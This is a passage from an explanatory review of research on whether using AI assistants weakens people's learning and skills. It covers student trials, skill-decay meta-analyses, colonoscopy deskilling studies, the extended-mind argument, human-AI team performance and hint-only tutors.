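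The pandemic is one possible explanation. Students who took the test in 2024 or 2025 had missed months of normal school, which may have harmed their ability to read word problems more than their ability to work with graphs. Leaving out test results from the pandemic period barely changed the estimate, but that check still included later students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted.

The records also don't show who used AI, and the students whose study time fell were not the ones whose answers the researchers analysed, so nobody can link a student's copied homework to that student's failed test questions. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS. AI is still the most likely explanation for the whole pattern, and supervised scores fell, as we would expect if students learn less when AI does the work. These records are the only evidence of this kind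 that covers years of ordinary study.

### Longer trials with students

*ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial by André Barcaui, a professor in Rio de Janeiro. He randomly assigned 120 business students to prepare a ten-minute presentation about artificial intelligence over up to two weeks, either with ChatGPT or without any chatbot. Forty-five days after this study period, he gave them a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, and the others got 68.5%.

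Contractor and Reyes found the opposite after a week, although their students also used ChatGPT to learn about an unfamiliar subject. Study time may explain much of the difference. Both groups in Contractor and Reyes's laboratory studied for the same amount of time, but Barcaui's students could stop when they liked. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on the assignment, 45% less than the 5.8 hours the others spent, so they could be expected to remember less.

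Barcaui's control group still did better after he adjusted for study time, and Dolan takes this as a sign that the ChatGPT group studied less well. That is possible, but the adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. A student who spent five hours with ChatGPT, when most needed only three, may have been unusually keen or confused, and so is not a fair match for a typical student who spent five hours without it.

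The trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students came back for the test, and although similar numbers dropped out of each group, the kinds of student who dropped out may have differed. All of them studied business at one university. ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch* adds that scores varied more among the ChatGPT users, so some of them evidently remembered a good deal. The result deserves attention mainly because so few other studies have tested students after such a long delay. For a student, it also matters how the 2.6 hours saved were used, since spending them on another course might be worth scoring 11 points lower on this one.

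A much larger trial suggests that AI can displace other study even when a university provides it as a tutor. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university, some of whom had access to an AI tutor built into their course. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor. Across all courses the estimate was 0.29 SD lower, significant only at the 10% level. Students with access also took part less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 SD, and the estimated losses were greater among those who were the first in their family to go to university.

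Final grades often include coursework, so they are a rougher measure than a supervised exam. But this trial is still a serious problem for the view that a chatbot designed for teaching is automatically safe. In Sierra Leone, where an AI tutor raised scores, pupils used it during lessons they would have attended anyway, whereas the American undergraduates could use theirs instead of the rest of the course.

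## The case that practised skills fade when AI takes over

Students who let AI do the work may never acquire a skill. Most people who use AI in their jobs already have the skills they need, and the worry is that they will lose them, which is known as deskilling. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

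An experienced person could get worse at working without AI in two ways. Her skill may fade from disuse, which would probably take months, and she would need practice to get it back. Or she may keep the skill but pay less attention because she has got used to the AI catching what she misses. That could happen within days and might pass as quickly. Few studies can distinguish between the two.

### How fast unused skills fade

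Psychologists measured the loss of unused skills long before AI assistants existed. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people at the end of their training and again after a period without practice. On average, people had lost 0.95 SD. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints their results by length of disuse:

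| Time without practice | Average loss (SD) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

The loss appears larger after a week than after two months because the rows come from different studies with different tasks, some of which, such as memorising nonsense syllables, are easy to forget. When Tatel averaged only the studies of movement skills from the same era, accuracy fell by just 0.13 SD within the first week. Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost more on mental tasks (1.15 SD) than on physical ones (0.75 SD), which is a bad sign for judgement.

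Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, updated the evidence with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, again only for skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 SD and speed by 0.06 SD for each month of disuse. People had lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Suppose junior doctors take a course in inserting breathing tubes. Before it they average 50 points for accuracy, with an SD of 10. The average gain from training in Tatel's data is 1.49 SD, so they finish the course with about 65 points. His formula for the loss of accuracy is:

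loss in SD = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without use

After six months they have lost 0.25 + 0.08 × 6 = 0.73 SD, or about 7 points, which leaves them at 58, roughly halfway back to where they began. After a year they have lost 1.21 SD and score about 53, so hardly any of the benefit remains.

The formula is crude. It gives a loss of 0.25 SD even when no time has passed, so it can't be right for the first few days. Some curves fitted the accuracy data better, but Tatel kept the straight line because the curves implied that people sometimes improve by not practising. Time without use also explains only about 14% of the real variation in how much accuracy people lose. Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had an occasional chance to use the skill.

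People also relearn faster than they first learned. In one of the earliest studies, published in 1906, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. A later researcher tested his own typing after gaps of 25 and 50 years, the second time when he was over 80. In these early studies, people usually restarted well below their old level but regained it in less time than they had first taken to reach it. A poor score on the first day without AI may therefore exaggerate how much skill a person has permanently lost.

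This research makes deskilling plausible, but it can't show how quickly AI users would lose their skills. The people in these studies mostly stopped using the skill altogether, whereas a doctor with an AI system still examines patients, often without the system. The newer figures also leave out purely mental skills, such as judging whether an argument is sound. Even for the skills they cover, *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) calls definitive answers about how much survives disuse "elusive".

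### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed.

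This fits the finding by Arthur and colleagues that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks, which suggests that disuse isn't the whole explanation. A pilot is still practising navigation in a way while the autopilot flies, but only when following what it is doing.

The study had no measurements from before these pilots began using automation, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they found hard. Researchers also disagree about whether manual skills survive. The doctors behind a well-known study of AI in colonoscopy cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

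In a more extreme case, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues found that accountants who lost their automated accounting system had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. The accountants had used the system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. This is a single case, and one would most expect people to forget a task after software has done it for years. Few workers have handed a task to a chatbot so completely or for so long.

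### Polish doctors on days without AI

The most widely cited evidence that using AI erodes skills comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study.

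Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, assigned at random by date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors themselves had got worse, then in about one of every 17 patients examined they found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one.

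The study found no such decline for the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after. But both are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change in either.

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the drop and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Fortune, 2025). In an earlier study that may help explain this, Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI. The doctors may have been waiting for the system to mark something instead of searching the bowel wall themselves.

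But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over the same months. The random dates don't solve this problem, because they only make days with AI comparable to days without it. The study compared days without AI to an earlier period, when nobody had it.

Budzyń and colleagues could rule out one other explanation for the drop in detection, a change in the patients' ages. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of patients over 60 and 15% of younger ones, for example, and the share of patients over 60 fell from 54% to 30%, the detection rate would fall from 28.5% to 22.5% even if the doctors performed just as well. But after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The share of men also grew from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas.

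The researchers could not adjust for factors they hadn't recorded, such as patients' family history or diet. Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were assigned to that group at random. If doctors chose to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

A heavier workload may also explain the drop. Doctors look for adenomas mainly while slowly withdrawing the camera, so busy doctors may withdraw it faster and miss more. The study did not report withdrawal times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. If similar clinics without AI had recorded their detection rates over the same months, a matching drop there would have suggested a cause other than AI.

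Some critics accept the drop but don't share the alarm about it. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were reallocating their skills. With AI watching for adenomas, doctors might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. That would be a sensible division of labour while the AI is on. But the study has no evidence that doctors became better at anything else, and on a day without AI, nobody is doing the part of the job they have neglected.

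In their reply, printed with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials. They also raise the possibility that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If using AI on some patients made some of those doctors less careful with the others, part of that 8-point difference would come from worse detection in the comparison group.

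### Norway and Japan find no loss

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the same worry with a better design. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study, so the trial did not come from people with a stake in proving it wrong. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

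| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and so more likely to have polyps. After adjustment for such differences, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03). Experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase.

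Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when people were tested. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others. The Norwegians had stopped using it, so a temporary dip in performance could have disappeared. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but had not lost their skill.

A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Its 53 doctors did colonoscopies both with and without AI over the same three years, much as the Polish doctors had done over three months. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve on their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that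 long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also acknowledges that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors normally improve with three more years of experience, and because the study had no group that never used AI, it can't show whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

The Norwegian result has the same weakness for the less experienced doctors. They were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

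The estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise. Their odds ratio after AI was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the lower end would mean their detection rate fell from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The AI also never helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Finally, the trial did not count polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before, so if they had become worse at spotting small growths, the Norwegian measure might have missed a similar loss.

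The three studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The drop in the Polish study is the only sign of deskilling among them, and that study had the weakest design and covered the shortest period. The customer-support agents also didn't get slower when their AI crashed. Having an AI system does not seem to make experienced workers lose their skills quickly, although a moderate loss remains possible.

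### A month of judging the news

The experiment closest to reasoning tested how well people spot fake news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 67 adults who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people first judged on their own whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

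People were 21 percentage points more accurate on an item after discussing it with the chatbot. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. With four new items per session, that is about three more wrong answers for every five people.

Accuracy fell less on the test at the start of each session. People took this test after two weeks without the chatbot, so it works as a delayed test of the earlier sessions' effects. Their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.127). Rani and colleagues infer that people recovered between sessions, and that the larger drop came at least partly from tiredness or short-lived dependence on the AI.

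A fall in vigilance would largely explain why people got worse at spotting fakes while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. Someone who has just watched a chatbot check four stories may look less carefully at the fifth. Tiredness alone is a weaker explanation, because the first session was as long as the last, but people may have been more bored by the third.

The evidence that people recovered is itself weak, though. The confidence interval for the test at the start of the session runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so people could have lost as much lasting skill as the later test suggests. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and each has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the two are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of roughly √(4.3² + 4.3²) = 6 points, so chance could easily produce an 8.5-point gap.

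The study also had no group that judged the news for a month without a chatbot. Such a group might have declined too, because people got bored or the later items were harder. The results support the paper's title insofar as people showed no sign of having learned to detect fakes. The paper's conclusion that AI undermines "long-term independent judgment" goes too far, because the only significant drop appeared minutes after people had used the AI.

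People's own impressions were no guide to whether their skills had improved. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical of the chatbot but came to believe it was teaching them something. One reported in week 4 having learned from it to check a story against several credible sources. This is good advice, but the group as a whole got no better at telling real news from fake.

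Other research on AI has the same gap. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that early studies do not establish a decline that persists after people stop using AI. To find one, researchers would have to take the AI away for weeks and test people several times. Scores that stayed low until people practised again would mean they had lost some of the skill, while scores that returned to normal within a day or two would mean they had only stopped paying attention.

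## The view that only the joint performance of person and AI matters

Most of the evidence on lost skills comes from testing people after taking the AI away. Someone who expects always to have the AI may ask why those scores matter, since we don't judge astronomers by what they can see without a telescope.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed studying a person and their tools, concepts and methods as a whole system, with the aim of making people intellectually more effective. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension they need and find a solution. This definition is more demanding than a joint score because it includes comprehension. By this definition, AI has hardly augmented the intellect of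 a student who hands in a chatbot's essay without understanding it, even though the student has a solution.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the stronger claim that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of its examples is Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about a second, so players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that everyone would call this process thinking if it happened in the head, and they see no reason to call it something else because it happens on a screen.

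Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

Four features of Otto's case persuaded Clark and Chalmers: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he wrote it down because he had once consciously accepted it. They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary. They thought the internet would lack several of these features for most people.

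An AI assistant on a phone is about as easy to consult as Otto's notebook, but Margondai and colleagues point out that it fails the condition of automatic trust. Otto doesn't check his notebook, whereas a sensible user checks what a chatbot says. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), for tools that extend thinking without requiring automatic trust. A chatbot's answer is usually new to the user, so it also lacks the fourth feature.

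Clark is more optimistic. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT, extended*. According to Margondai and colleagues, the paper describes a convergence between the extended mind and AI systems that retrieve outside documents to answer questions, which is roughly what Otto does. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, Clark expects people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I.", but he adds that the outside information must be properly integrated with what the brain knows.

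An assistant could be part of someone's mind without making the rest of that mind unimportant. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people always carry with them are of interest in their own right. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) start from the same philosophy and conclude that generative AI is likely to replace students' own thinking.

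The practical case for joint scores doesn't depend on this philosophy. If people will do their work with AI, an employer needs to know how well they do it with AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) extends this argument to testing AI models and proposes evaluating them together with their users.

### When teams do worse than the AI alone

Writers on the extended mind expect people and tools to contribute different things. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes a description of these contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". If people and AI complement each other in this way, a team should do better than either alone.

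Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared joint performance with solo performance using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was stronger. Where people were better at the task, the team beat both by 0.46 SD. Where the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 SD short of the AI. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns with an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks:

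| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person who disagrees with the AI has to decide which of them to believe. If their errors are independent, only the person is right on about 15% of the hotel reviews (0.55 × 0.27), and only the AI is right on about 33% (0.45 × 0.73). The AI is therefore right more than two-thirds of the time when they disagree, and people who choose their own answer too often lower the team's score. On the birds, under the same assumption, the person is right in about 61% of the cases where only one of them is right.

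Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, unaided skill improves joint performance, and even people who think that only joint performance matters have a reason to care about it. But the experiments compared different tasks, so they don't prove that training someone in a task would help that person work better with an AI.

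The analysis may also leave out some of the best cases for teamwork. It required a score for the person alone and the AI alone, which excludes tasks that neither can do without the other. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Teams that created something, such as a text or an image, outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.19 SD, but that could be due to chance.

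Some teams of people and AI do succeed at work similar to Nadia's job of checking research reports. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites a study by Woelfle and colleagues (2024) in which people and AI together appraised systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. In medicine, by contrast, Margondai and colleagues cite a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

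### Do people add anything to newer models?

The 2024 analysis mostly covered simpler AI systems from before ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. This shortfall was 0.20 SD after they removed outlying experiments. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so there is little sign that teamwork has become better or worse.

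Only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured whether it helped people. Most research on working with AI therefore can't show whether the person contributed anything. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits to people, so the 0.53 SD figure may be too high. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although the experiments may have differed in other ways.

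The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so it lags behind the newest models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, on forecasting how well new business ventures would do. Combining the model's predictions with those of the best human forecaster did not improve on the model's alone. The researchers combined the two sets of predictions afterwards, so people had no chance to question the model or learn from it.

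Even a person who is much less accurate than an AI can help it by being right about the few cases it gets wrong, provided that someone can tell which cases those are. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found that combining people's and AI's answers in image classification improved accuracy by 4.2% when their errors were only weakly correlated, and made no significant difference when the correlation was higher.

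*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models from late 2026. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 82.2 for teamwork at a high reasoning setting, which the researchers considered far from perfect. But its partners were other AI models, so the score doesn't show how much a person would add. On tasks where the newest models are clearly better than people, the older results suggest that a person who reviews every answer and makes the final decision will often lower the joint score.

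### Consultants with a persuasive wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. About half the consultants did 18 tasks that the AI could handle, such as developing ideas for a new product. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Weaker consultants gained the most.

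The other half worked on a brand strategy case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. The AI could process the spreadsheet but missed an important clue in the interview notes.

| Group | Correct | Average rating for coherence | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 |
| GPT-4 and a lesson in prompts | 60% | 7.3 | 26 |

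The share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among AI users, a relative drop of nearly a quarter, though articles often report it as 19%. The lesson in writing prompts didn't help and may have done harm, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders also rated the AI users' answers as more coherent, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often.

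This result shows that the consultants performed worse with AI than without it on one task. The researchers had picked the task for that purpose, so the result can't show how often such tasks come up. It also doesn't show that the consultants had lost any skill. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a newer experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, found that AI raised the quality of work by 0.34 standard deviations on average. The gain on agentic tasks was smaller and not statistically significant.

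### People overrate what they do with AI

People could decide when to use AI if they could tell when it had helped. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found that people using ChatGPT-4o on logical reasoning problems from the admission test for US law schools were overconfident about their results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the two studies had 246 and 452 participants. In the earlier one, people with AI scored about 3 points above the usual level for the test, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so participants had reason to be careful.

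The people who do worst on a test without AI usually overestimate themselves the most, but people who used AI overestimated their scores by similar amounts however well they did. One plausible reason is that they all had fluent, confident explanations in front of them, whether or not the answers were right.

AI doesn't distort every judgement people make about themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. On average, they underestimated their scores by between half a question and one question, and the size of the error didn't differ significantly between those who had used AI and those who hadn't. But they were predicting a future score, not rating work they had just done with AI.

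Experts can misjudge the benefit too. Margondai and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. AI tools from early 2025 made them 19% slower, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and the tools have since changed, but the result is a good reason to measure joint performance rather than ask people about it.

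### If the AI is missing or wrong

Critics of the view that only joint performance matters reply that the AI may be unavailable when someone needs it, that it may be wrong, and that someone has to notice when it is.

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers addressed the worry that a tool might be unavailable when someone needs it. They argued that brains also fail temporarily, such as when people are asleep or drunk, and nobody concludes from this that memory isn't part of the mind. They thought it was enough for a tool to be available in most situations where it would be useful.

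The example of Nadia and Omar shows how much the assistant's availability matters. Nadia found 17 errors with the assistant. Six weeks later, when both worked without it, she found 11 and Omar found 13. If the assistant is available for a share *a* of her reports, she finds 17*a* + 11(1 − *a*) errors on average, which is more than 13 when *a* exceeds one-third. The council could also give Omar the assistant, and his extra skill might then make him the better of the two.

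The objection that AI may sometimes be unavailable therefore weakens as access to it improves. It remains strong for work that can't wait and where even a rare AI failure would be dangerous, such as flying an aircraft. In most offices, losing access to AI is inconvenient but obvious, and people can postpone the work or ask a colleague.

The objection that the AI may be wrong gets weaker as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, with independent errors. When only one of them is right, it is the AI about 83% of the time, so a person who overrules it on a hunch will usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The consultants' case was too hard for GPT-4 in 2023, but a later model may well solve it.

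People still need to notice the remaining errors when an AI becomes more accurate. In the same example, recognising every case in which the AI was wrong and the person was right would raise accuracy from 95% to 99%, eliminating four-fifths of the errors. But people may look less carefully when the AI is usually right. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another study they cite, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

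Another AI could do some of the checking. For their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues used OpenAI's models to select studies and extract the results, and an Anthropic model to audit samples of this work. They also checked 30 papers themselves at each step. They want larger independent audits because models from different companies may make similar errors, so two models can agree and both be wrong.

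Scoring joint performance also requires knowing the right answers. Nadia's 17 out of 20 is meaningful only because whoever wrote the test knew where the 20 errors were. Sometimes the answer becomes clear later, as when a new business fails or a program crashes. But a council that acts on a flawed report may never find out unless the person responsible for checking the AI's work knows enough to see the flaw. In such work, noticing errors is part of the joint performance, and a test measures it only if it includes cases that the AI gets wrong.

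## Whether the way AI is used decides the outcome

In the experiments with fractions, Python and ChatGPT essays, people who asked AI for hints or explanations later did better without it than people who had it do the work. These results don't establish that the kind of request made the difference, because people chose what to ask, and those who asked for hints may have been more able or more motivated from the start. Optimists and pessimists about AI often agree that asking for explanations helps people learn and asking for answers harms them. If they are right, schools and employers would mostly need to teach people to ask better questions.

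### Why people who ask for hints may do better anyway

Suppose 100 students practise fractions with an AI assistant, and what they ask it for has no effect on what they learn. Fifty are good at fractions and will solve 80% of the problems on a later test. The other fifty are weak and will solve 50%. Forty of the good students ask for hints and ten ask for answers, while ten of the weak students ask for hints and forty ask for answers. The students who asked for hints will average (40 × 80 + 10 × 50) / 50 = 74%, and those who asked for answers will average 56%, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from how good the students already were.

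*Designing Against Deskilling* gives evidence of this kind of self-selection. In its experiment on fractions, people who asked for the full answer on an extra 10% of the practice problems had 32% lower odds of solving each test problem. But people who doubted they could do the problems without AI asked for answers much more often, and they also did worse on the test. So did people who don't enjoy hard thinking. The 32% figure allows for differences in confidence, but confidence is only a rough guide to skill, and the experiment had no pretest.

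*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* measured how well people solved logic puzzles before they had any help. Among people with the same initial ability, those who spent more time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests was not associated with improvement. Even with the pretest, the researchers don't treat this as proof that working alone for longer caused the improvement, because people who think for longer before asking may find puzzles more interesting.

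To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to decide who gets which kind.

### A tutor that only gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. They assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

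During practice, the control group had only the textbook and their notes. The other two groups also had a chatbot based on GPT-4. One group's chatbot was an ordinary assistant that usually gave the solution when asked. The other group's was a tutor instructed to give hints and never the full solution. One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The assistant would typically give the equation, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. The tutor would ask students what they had done so far, and might then ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

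| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Change from control | Exam score (out of 100) | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | | 32 | |
| Answer-giving assistant | 42 | +48% | 27 | −17% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65 | +127% | 32 | No reliable difference |

The group with the assistant lost 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD, much the same as in the better-designed fractions experiment. The tutor's users did about as well on the exam as the control group, although they had more than doubled their practice scores. The confidence interval for their exam result runs from about 3 points below the control group to 2 points above it. Even the top of that range is only 0.08 SD, so the hints can't have helped much more than a textbook did.

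Students with the assistant didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

The comparison between the two chatbots is flawed because they differed in more than whether they gave hints or answers. Teachers had written a correct solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem, and only the tutor had these. When the researchers repeatedly asked the assistant for the answers, it was right 51% of the time. Its users may have done worse in the exam because it taught them wrong methods.

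Bastani and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether students did worse on an exam problem when the assistant tended to make logical errors on the matching practice problem. They found no significant effect and concluded that students did worse mainly because they had copied answers. Students with the assistant most often just asked it for the answer. The assistant's arithmetic errors also lowered their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

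Copying is a plausible explanation, but these estimates are imprecise. Taken at face value, they imply that the assistant's errors caused about a third of the exam loss. The loss on problems the assistant always got right was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they would mislead fewer students, but students could also copy from them more successfully.

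The exam came right after practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss lasted. The trial supports the claim that a chatbot that gives answers can harm learning, but not the claim that a chatbot that gives hints improves learning.

### Answers that people can learn from

Other experiments found that people can learn from finished answers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received worked solutions from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help.

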